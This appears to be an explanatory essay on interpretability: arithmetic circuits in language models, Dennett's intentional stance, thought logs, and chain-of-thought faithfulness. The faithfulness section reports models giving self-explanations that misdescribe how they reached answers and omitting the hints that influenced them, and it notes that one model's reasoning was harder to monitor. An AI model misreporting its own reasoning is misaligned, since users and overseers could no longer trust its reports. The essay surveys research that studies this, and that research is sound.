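In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that a network's training history is opaque, even though developers can record every weight at every step. They use the term learning opacity for not understanding how the weights changed during training, and distinguish it from not knowing why the finished network makes a prediction. Secrecy cannot explain learning opacity, because researchers who have the code, the data and all the settings can rerun the whole process and still not understand it.

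They say trained networks are harder to understand because these networks share properties with complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to starting conditions. They illustrate this sensitivity with a formula from population biology, in which each value *x* gives the next as 4*x*(1 − *x*). A starting value of 0.51 gives a tenth result of about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996.

Stein and Raidl think that in neural networks, the method of choosing the starting weights matters more than their exact values. Developers draw these weights at random from a probability distribution, and changing one parameter of the distribution can determine whether a network learns at all. In one experiment they cite, the choice of method changed errors on new examples by up to 12 per cent. In the extreme case where both weights start at zero, the two-weight network never learns, because both changes are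 zero. Stein and Raidl admit that their argument depends on what counts as a small change in the method, so the comparison with the population formula is loose.

Feedback makes the process harder to analyse. Each weight's next change depends on the loss, which depends on all the other weights. In the two-weight network, the output was equally wrong at both starting points, but the first step raised *w*₁ by 0.1 from one and by 0.2 from the other because *w*₂ was different. The new *w*₁ then affected the next change to *w*₂. A mathematician can still predict roughly where these two weights will settle, since the difference between their squares barely changes during training. Researchers struggle to find a useful theory of this kind for realistic networks, so they generalise from experiments, whose results sometimes fail to replicate.

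Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In an early study, researchers trained a network to classify shapes and found that its accuracy on new images depended on when they switched from simple shapes to more varied ones. In another study, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice, and this reversed the trained system's answers on 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to have this effect, so the result does not show that such small changes usually matter this much.

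Stein and Raidl discuss networks that learn from labelled examples and pass information in one direction. The argument about feedback plausibly applies to language models, which also learn by gradient descent, but Stein and Raidl do not test this. People can also understand a machine without knowing how its design came about, as when a student learns the adder from its wiring diagram. Learning opacity therefore removes one way to understand a network, but people can still try to study the finished network directly.

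### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a good test of that approach because most people know at least one way to do it and can check the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, answers 36 + 59 without writing out its working. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built a "replacement model" out of features that are easier to label than neurons, then traced which features affected which others.

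Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths lead to 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

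Neither path carries a 1 from one column to the next. In longhand addition, the carry makes the answer 95 rather than 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses its rough estimate of 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer, as long as it is closer to the correct number than to any other number with the same last digit.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but the researchers also found it active in text that contained no sums. One example was a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959. The model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers suppressed the feature for 6 and 9 and activated the one for 9 and 9 instead, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the last digit now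 came from 9 + 9 = 18. This is stronger evidence than a pattern of activity alone, because changing the feature changed the output in a predictable way.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by whatever means gave correct predictions. A user could check the sum with the model's explanation, but it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. This is only one question put to one model, and we would need much broader evidence to know whether people can ever rely on a system's explanations of itself.

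The traced account is a simplification. The replacement model only approximates the original, and the researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand. They gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A bag of heuristics, or a set of clocks

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes addition in language models quite differently. It examines individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Many of the neurons important for arithmetic responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raised the model's preference for certain answers. For example, one neuron in the smaller Llama model was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180.

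That neuron helps with 226 − 68, but it promotes 31 different answers. Suppose a second neuron promotes answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third promotes answers between 140 and 165. Only 158 is promoted by all three, although none of them subtracts 68 from 226. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the neurons contribute in no particular order. These heuristics come from training, unlike Deep Blue's scoring formula, which people wrote.

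When the researchers kept about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) active as normal in each of the later layers and held the rest at their average activity, the smaller Llama model could still reproduce most of its arithmetic. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. However, they had first chosen the types by looking at patterns of activity, and they counted an overlap above 60 per cent as a match. A neuron labelled "results between 150 and 180" can therefore also do other things.

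Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number both by its position along a line and by angles on several circles, like the hands of clocks that take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round once. The line and circles together form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, one adds their angles:

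| Steps in one turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The position along the line distinguishes 95 from 195. A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine, and add two angles α and β using the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the similar one for sines.

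To test whether GPT-J used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded its activity on one sum, then gave it another sum with a different first number. They replaced the activity for that number with an artificial version of the activity for the original number, built from the line and the four circles. This raised the model's preference for the original answer by up to 7.21 on its internal scale, compared with 8.34 when they used the complete recorded activity and 3.09 when they fitted an ordinary polynomial with as many terms. The helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size on three of five other tasks, including whole-number division by 5, so the models may also represent numbers in ways it does not capture. Llama3.1-8B correctly answered 98.0 per cent of the sums of numbers from 0 to 99, but GPT-J only 80.5 per cent.

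Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, and like one position on the ten-step clock when studied as part of the whole pattern. Anthropic's two paths also resemble a neuron for a range of results combined with one for a last digit. The researchers disagree about whether these parts together form an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think circular patterns of this kind are only part of a more complicated mechanism. There is no such dispute about the adder because its designer wrote down the algorithm.

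Research in 2026 extended both accounts but did not settle the disagreement. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of important neurons that all three formats shared. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying activity from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

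Those neurons clearly carry the information that determines the answer. But the copied activity came from a run in which the model had already solved the same calculation, so the experiment is better evidence of where the model computes the answer than of how. In the largest of the three models, an average of only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons across the four operations received exactly the same heuristic labels in every format. Naganna and colleagues tested only elementary whole-number arithmetic, in models that had not been further trained to follow instructions.

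### Carries that come out as fractions

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied longer sums, which require a model to carry. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, add three ten-digit numbers 10,000 times. A pupil or a chain of adders starts from the right, so each carry is ready when it is needed. But a language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to allow for a carry before it has written the digits that produce it.

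The researchers propose that the model estimates how strongly the columns to the right are pushing towards a carry. In their example, 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. The push into the hundreds column is therefore

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors are most likely when the true value is near a whole number. A true value of 0.98 might easily come out as 1.01 and produce a carry that should not be there, while 1.51 would almost never come out below 1 or above 2. Wen and colleagues found that the model's errors did peak near whole numbers, with very few halfway between them. The best fit gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a value 0.02 from a whole number leads to an error about 34 per cent of the time, and a value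 0.1 away about 2 per cent of the time.

This looks like a case of what Smolensky described. "Add the column and the carry" predicts most of the digits, but explaining the errors requires the continuous quantity. When the model wrote the wrong digit, the researchers could often recover the correct one from its internal activity. They trained simple decoders to read the column total and the carry, and used them to overrule inconsistent digits, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent. In a related test, supplying the true carry helped much more than supplying the true column total, so the carry was the weak point. A decoder can extract information that the model does not use, but the researchers also pushed the activity towards a higher carry and the output digit changed, which is better evidence of a causal role. They did not trace the circuit that computes the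 estimate.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In an imaginary exchange in Turing's 1950 paper, a questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing thought a machine imitating a person would have to make such mistakes deliberately, because perfect arithmetic would give it away, but language models make them without any instruction to do so.

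Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested this systematically in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random sums and asked each model to write just the answer, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. All the models that worked without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models released since then may have quite different error rates.

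Most of the mistakes were recognisable. In a misalignment error, the model appears to shift one number sideways before adding. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. The table shows how many of each model's wrong answers fit either description.

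| Model | Share of its errors due to misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

These figures are shares of each model's errors, so a high figure does not mean that the model was often wrong. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 erred mostly by misaligning the numbers.

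GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three. Before the network processes a number, a separate program cuts it into three-digit tokens, starting from the left. A 60-digit number becomes twenty equal tokens, but a 59-digit number becomes nineteen and a final token of two digits. These shorter tokens seem to cause the model to misalign numbers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 cut numbers up similarly, and their misalignment errors also rose and fell in a cycle of three. Bie and colleagues found no such cycle in the models that process one digit at a time, though those models misaligned numbers more often overall.

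A user who expects longer sums to be harder would predict that GPT-5 does better with 59 digits than with 60, and she would probably be wrong. The rules of addition would not help her, because the difference comes from how the system prepares its input. The fx-83W calculator's percentage key also produced results its users did not expect. But the same keystrokes on that calculator always give the same result, and the manufacturer's guide states a rule, whereas GPT-5's developers did not write a rule that made it worse at 59 digits.

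Bie and colleagues suggest a simple model of close carry errors. If a sum contains *n* close carries and the system gets each one wrong independently with probability *p*, it gets all of them right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.02, a value chosen for illustration, and *n* is 20. The probability of getting every close carry right is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so a system that handles 98 per cent of close carries correctly still fails on about a third of such sums. Here *n* counts only the columns that total 9 or 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 give one of those totals, whether or not a carry comes in from the right, so a sum with 20 close carries would have roughly 100 digits. A 25-digit sum would have about five, and the probability of getting them all right would be about 90 per cent.

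To test the idea, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each system got right before its first error. The results were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several systems made fewer errors than predicted on the last close carry. Errors are most likely in columns where Wen and colleagues' estimate would be near a whole number, although the two teams studied different systems and kinds of sums. In the chain of adders, *p* is zero, so the length of the number makes no difference.

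Training does not have to produce arithmetic like this. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to add six-digit numbers accurately, then worked out which algorithms it had learned. They copied its weights into a larger network and trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. The larger network was also accurate, and it used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction. They could study their network with its one narrow task in mind, whereas a general language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text.

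Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum, and unlike the other models, it did not become less accurate on longer sums. A user can read such a script, and the program that runs it adds by written rules. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not run code or copied the result incorrectly.

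## Understanding a system by its beliefs, goals and explanations

It took a team of specialists to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and their account is still a simplification. People understand one another without this kind of analysis. Someone who hears her neighbour say he has run out of milk can predict that he will go to the shop, though she knows nothing about what is happening in his brain. If a user could understand an AI system in the same way, through its beliefs and goals, she might not need to know what its weights do.

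### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting a system's behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance predicts behaviour from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do its job. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those goals.

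Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. In many older models, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch, so we can predict from the physical stance that the heating will come on. We can make the same prediction from the design stance, because thermostats are designed to turn on the heating when a room is colder than the setting. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as believing the room is too cold and wanting it warmer, so we predict that it will turn on the heating.

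The intentional stance adds nothing to our understanding of a thermostat, and it can mislead. A person who wanted a warm room would close an open window, but a thermostat only keeps the boiler running. If its wires are broken, its supposed beliefs and goals don't explain why the room stays cold, and someone has to look at the wiring.

The intentional stance is far more useful with chess programs. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best ones had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Their opponents could still predict moves by working out what the best move would be. If the program's queen is under attack and has only one safe square, a player who doesn't know how the program searches can still predict that the queen will move there. The stance usually doesn't single out one move, but it rules out most of the legal ones. Dennett pointed out in *True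 Believers* (1981) that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

These predictions assume that the program works as designed and that the design is good. Early chess programs often looked ahead only a fixed number of moves. If such a program found that it would lose a bishop on the last move it could examine, it might give away a pawn to delay the loss beyond the end of its search, so that giving up the pawn appeared to save the bishop. An opponent who assumed that the program wanted to keep its pieces would not have expected this, but one who knew how far it searched could have.

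The stance also gives less precise predictions when the program plays much better than the person making them. She can still predict that the program will win, but she can't always predict its next move, since anyone who could do that could play as well as the program does.

The physical stance is hopeless in practice for a language model. The design stance gives some useful predictions. A user who knows that developers trained the model to continue text, and then to be helpful, will expect fluent answers even on subjects where the model is unreliable. If she also knows how the system splits numbers into chunks, she can predict that GPT-5 will add 60-digit numbers more accurately than 59-digit ones. She takes the intentional stance when she treats the model as a well-read assistant that wants to help. If she asks for a dessert recipe and mentions that a guest is allergic to nuts, she expects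 one without almonds, and she will usually be right.

It is hard to know in advance where such predictions will fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes tests that psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs. In one story, a person finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn. She cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, passed standard tests of this kind. Tomer Ullman then altered the stories to remove the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent, and found many cases in which the model still attributed the false belief to the person. Anyone who had taken its earlier answers as a sign that it understood beliefs would have expected it to answer these correctly.

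Dennett observed that when we predict someone's behavior from their beliefs and goals and the prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information, and only later doubt their rationality. This explanation fits GPT-3.5's failures fairly well. Another team found that many errors on the altered stories disappeared when the text explained that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. Newer models may not need this explained. But the user learns what information the model lacked only after the prediction has failed, and a person who can follow the standard story would almost never lack it.

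A contribution to the online discussion *Grokking the intentional stance* argues that an intentional description should match the causes of a system's behaviour as closely as possible if it is to keep working in new situations. This requires further assumptions about how the system is built and how it learns. We can make those assumptions about other people without noticing because they are built much as we are.

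### A thermostat with three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought people should take talk of machine beliefs literally, within limits. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He gave it one goal, which is that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no beliefs about the weather or whether the heating is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything.

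McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the example because its simplicity shows what the claim involves, and partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. He still saw a small benefit, since thermostats measure temperature in many different ways but the same three beliefs describe them all.

His stronger examples were programs. Even someone with the complete code may not be able to observe a program's current state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. If a shared computer refuses to run a user's program, the system may believe that the user does not want to run it, that the program has just run, that the user has used up his quota, or that the program needs something unavailable. McCarthy thought that a person could often test these possibilities with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

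This approach can also help rule out possible causes of a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water temperature. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

One objection is that attributing beliefs to a machine is only a convenience. An engineer who understands the thermostat can do without its beliefs, so they seem to reflect other people's ignorance rather than anything about the machine. Dennett considered an extreme version of this objection, which he credits to Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs. If beliefs are only a convenience for limited observers, then from the Martians' point of view, people would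 have no beliefs either.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares without seeing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. He argued that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. He did not count an object as having beliefs if the stance gives no new predictions about it. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that the lectern will not move, which everyone already knew.

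The reply is most convincing for systems that reach the same goal in many different ways. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this a condition for saying that a system has beliefs at all. An animal seeks food in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers those behaviours and no others. A simple thermostat seems to fail this test, because one mechanism explains everything it does. A chess program is harder to classify, because it wins pieces in many ways but may find them all with a single search procedure.

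John Searle rejected the whole approach. According to Frasca-Spada's *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, Searle wrote his Chinese room argument in reply to McCarthy's paper. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules for matching symbols. His replies are sensible, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this must be false.

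A user can leave open the dispute over whether a system really has beliefs. Dennett wrote that the prediction is the same whether one calls what the chess program has "beliefs" or stored information. The user needs to know whether the pattern will continue in cases she has not seen, and she cannot learn that from an argument about real belief.

### A log of attitudes

Users can judge a system's beliefs and goals only from its behaviour, but specialists can also record the activity inside a network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes using these records to find out what a system believes and wants. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Believing a proposition, wanting it to be true and giving it a probability of 0.5 are all examples of propositional attitudes.

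Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough to understand a system. Suppose specialists find that a lending system represents the claim that a certain group is often denied loans. The system might represent this as a fact about the world or as a goal, and the two would lead to very different decisions.

He wants to produce a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The idea resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Researchers can come close to such complete knowledge of a computer program, though nobody has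 it of a person.

Chalmers does not assume that AI systems have minds. He allows for "generalised" attitudes, such as a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees and its aim of bringing the temperature to 70. His proposal is mainly for specialists, though he thinks that adding the reasons for each attitude could make a log more useful to ordinary people.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes "this claim or that one" for every other claim. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes. Deciding what counts as evidence of an attitude is more difficult. Specialists can examine what causes a pattern of activity or how it affects the output, but Chalmers doubts that either is enough by itself.

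In one experiment, researchers found the activity in GPT-J that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edited the model to answer "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it believed the new claim. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences.

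Kenneth Li and colleagues had better results with a network they trained to play the board game Othello. They used a probe, a small program that learns to read information from a network's activity, to tell which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the activity to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board, so the activity also affected the moves.

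But researchers could train that probe only because they knew the true position, and for many real subjects they have no record of the truth. They also had to choose each claim before testing for it, whereas a log should include attitudes nobody expected. Methods that extract features from a network can find unexpected concepts, but do not yet reliably show how those concepts combine into claims. None of these methods obviously extends to goals.

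What a system represents may depend partly on its surroundings, too. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control unit could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to them, so nothing inside the unit makes it about heat. Chalmers notes that the most popular theories also give the environment a role in determining what a thought is about, so a log of a system's thoughts might need information from outside the system. He expects the research to take decades.

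### One system, many characters

On some questions, current language models give no stable answer, or one that changes with the prompt. Chalmers compares this to people who half believe something. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, offers a different explanation. A model learns from text by a huge number of people and can continue it in many voices. In their view, the user talks to a character the model is playing. The character may have beliefs and goals as a character in a play does, but the model has no single set of its own.

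Their best example is a game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person who has chosen a lemon has to answer every question about the lemon. At the end of a game with a language model, the user can ask what the object was, then regenerate the reply several times. The model may name a different object each time, with each one fitting all its earlier answers. In that case the model had no object in mind during the game, so even a specialist could not have found one.

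This behaviour depends on how developers set up the system. A model that writes "lemon" in a chain of thought and can still read that text later could keep to its choice.

The role-play view is less convincing about facts. A model playing a liar who claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has to avoid saying Paris, and to be believable it has to get most other things right. That requires information that does not belong to any one character. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on studies of networks' internal workings to argue that models form concepts and connect them into facts, but also use cruder shortcuts. A model's information may therefore stay fairly stable while its goals change with the character it plays.

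Developers also train chatbots to respond as a helpful assistant in most conversations. This is probably much of the reason why the intentional stance works in everyday use. The user has learned what that character tends to do, and her predictions may fail if a prompt leads the model to play a different character.

### Whether a chain of thought reports the real reasons

A user can also ask the system why it gave an answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 was unfaithful. People's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable too.

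Researchers can test for some kinds of unfaithfulness without tracing a network. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers usually look for this mention in the chain of thought, the text the model writes before its answer.

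In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one answer and a correct answer placed in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39 per cent.

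When a model mentions hints this rarely, the absence of a mention is weak evidence that a hint did not affect the answer. Suppose a hint determines half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. Out of 1,000 answers, the hint determines 500, and 375 of these do not mention it. The 500 answers that the hint did not affect do not mention it either. If a user reads an explanation that does not mention the hint, the probability that the hint determined the answer falls only from 50 per cent to 375/875, or about 43 per cent.

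Reasoning models are still more faithful than models without this training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, the hints in that study tested only whether a model would go along with someone's stated opinion, and the questions all came from a single set of examinations.

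What a user learns also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, with their final answers. In 55.4 per cent of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, so a user who read only the answer would not learn about the hint. This figure comes from matching keywords, so it shows that the text mentioned the hint, but not that the hint affected the answer.

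*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) addresses that weakness by having a language model judge whether the text really reports the hint. It also disputes the usual conclusion from such tests, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since it might describe several real steps and leave out one influence. Chalmers similarly distinguishes chains of thought that misreport a process from those that are incomplete. But if a user wants to know whether a professor's opinion changed the answer, an explanation that omits this influence is as unhelpful as one that denies it.

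A hint may also work in ways that are hard to put into words. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might cause an obvious error in reasoning, change how the model first frames the question, or add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In the last case, a reader might find nothing wrong with any single sentence. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and measured how its final answers changed.

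Hint tests may exaggerate how uninformative chains of thought usually are, because a model can take the answer straight from the hint without writing any reasoning. When a problem is too long to solve without written steps, later steps depend on earlier ones, so the text is more likely to contain part of the real process. Even then, some of the reasoning may not contribute to the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

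Faithfulness also does not necessarily improve as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Using explanations to predict a model

An explanation can be incomplete and still help a user predict what a system will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) tests whether language models' explanations of their answers help in this way. In one example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A person who accepts this explanation will predict that the model also says penguins can fly. If the model says they cannot, the explanation has misled her, even though that answer is correct. The models tested, including GPT-4, often gave explanations that led to wrong predictions, and the explanations people found more plausible did not lead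 to more accurate ones.

Harry Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with newer models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They tested 18 models on questions about health, business and ethics. An observer saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, either with or without the model's explanation. If the observer was right with probability *a* without the explanation and *b* with it, the researchers measured the gain as

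(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

This is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed. If accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent, for example, errors would fall from 20 to 15 per cent, a gain of 25 per cent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across models. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of its answers, including those from stronger models. This suggests that a model's own explanations contained some information about it that an outsider could not easily guess.

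However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were seriously misleading, and the observers were language models. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that people would benefit, since they might ignore a useful detail or trust a misleading explanation because it reads well.

A user can also predict a model's answer without knowing how the model produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would still help a user predict its answers to other short sums, but not which ones it gets wrong.

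## Human biases and machine heuristics compared

People often cannot report how they reached a judgement, so since the 1970s psychologists have learned about human judgement by studying its errors. A mental shortcut that usually works tends to fail in recognisable ways. Researchers have begun to study the errors of AI systems for the same reason.

### Neglecting base rates

A heuristic is a shortcut that replaces a difficult question with an easier one and often gives a good answer. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm of logic, probability or accuracy. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) uses an example from vision to show how a heuristic can produce a bias. People judge distance partly by sharpness, which usually works because distant objects look less sharp. In poor visibility, nearby objects look less sharp too, so people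 overestimate how far away they are.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities by similar shortcuts. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They had to give the probability that each sketch described an engineer. The researchers told some participants that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. These proportions are the base rates. By Bayes's rule,

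odds of an engineer = (engineers / lawyers) × (how often the sketch fits engineers / how often it fits lawyers)

Suppose a sketch fits engineers twice as often as it fits lawyers. In the group with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the odds that it describes an engineer are (70/30) × 2, or 4.67 to 1, which is a probability of 82 per cent. In the group with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, they are (30/70) × 2, or 0.86 to 1, which is 46 per cent. Whatever the sketch, the odds in the first group should be (70/30)², or about 5.44, times the odds in the second.

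Participants in the two conditions gave almost the same answers. One sketch described a capable, well-liked man called Dick and contained nothing relevant to his profession. The probability that he was an engineer was therefore 70 per cent in one condition and 30 per cent in the other, but participants in both judged it to be 50 per cent. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70 and 30 per cent respectively. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judged how closely each sketch resembled their stereotype of an engineer and ignored the base rate. They called this shortcut the representativeness heuristic.

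They used the same heuristic to explain a different mistake. They told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. The proportion of boys varies more in small samples, so the smaller hospital would have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25. Only 21 students chose the smaller hospital. Another 21 chose the larger, and 53 thought the numbers would be about the same.

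### When a simple rule does better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long disputed the idea that heuristics are mainly a source of error. Among other things, he objects to the way experimenters ask their questions. Suppose 1 per cent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cases, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Most people struggle to work out the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer, but counts make it easier. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8 per cent. In a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, counts raised the share of answers that followed Bayes's rule from 16 to 46 per cent.

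Gigerenzer also argues that a shortcut can be more accurate than a method that uses more information. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, describe the statistical reason, which is a trade-off between two sources of error in a forecast:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means how far the forecasts are off on average. Variance measures how much they would change if the forecaster had learned from a different sample of past data, and noise is the part that nobody could predict. Leaving out noise, the error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a complicated method has no bias but a variance of 9. The simple rule's error is then 5 and the complicated method's is 9. With nine times as much data, both variances might fall to a ninth, which would lower the complicated method's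 error to 1 and the simple rule's only to about 4.1.

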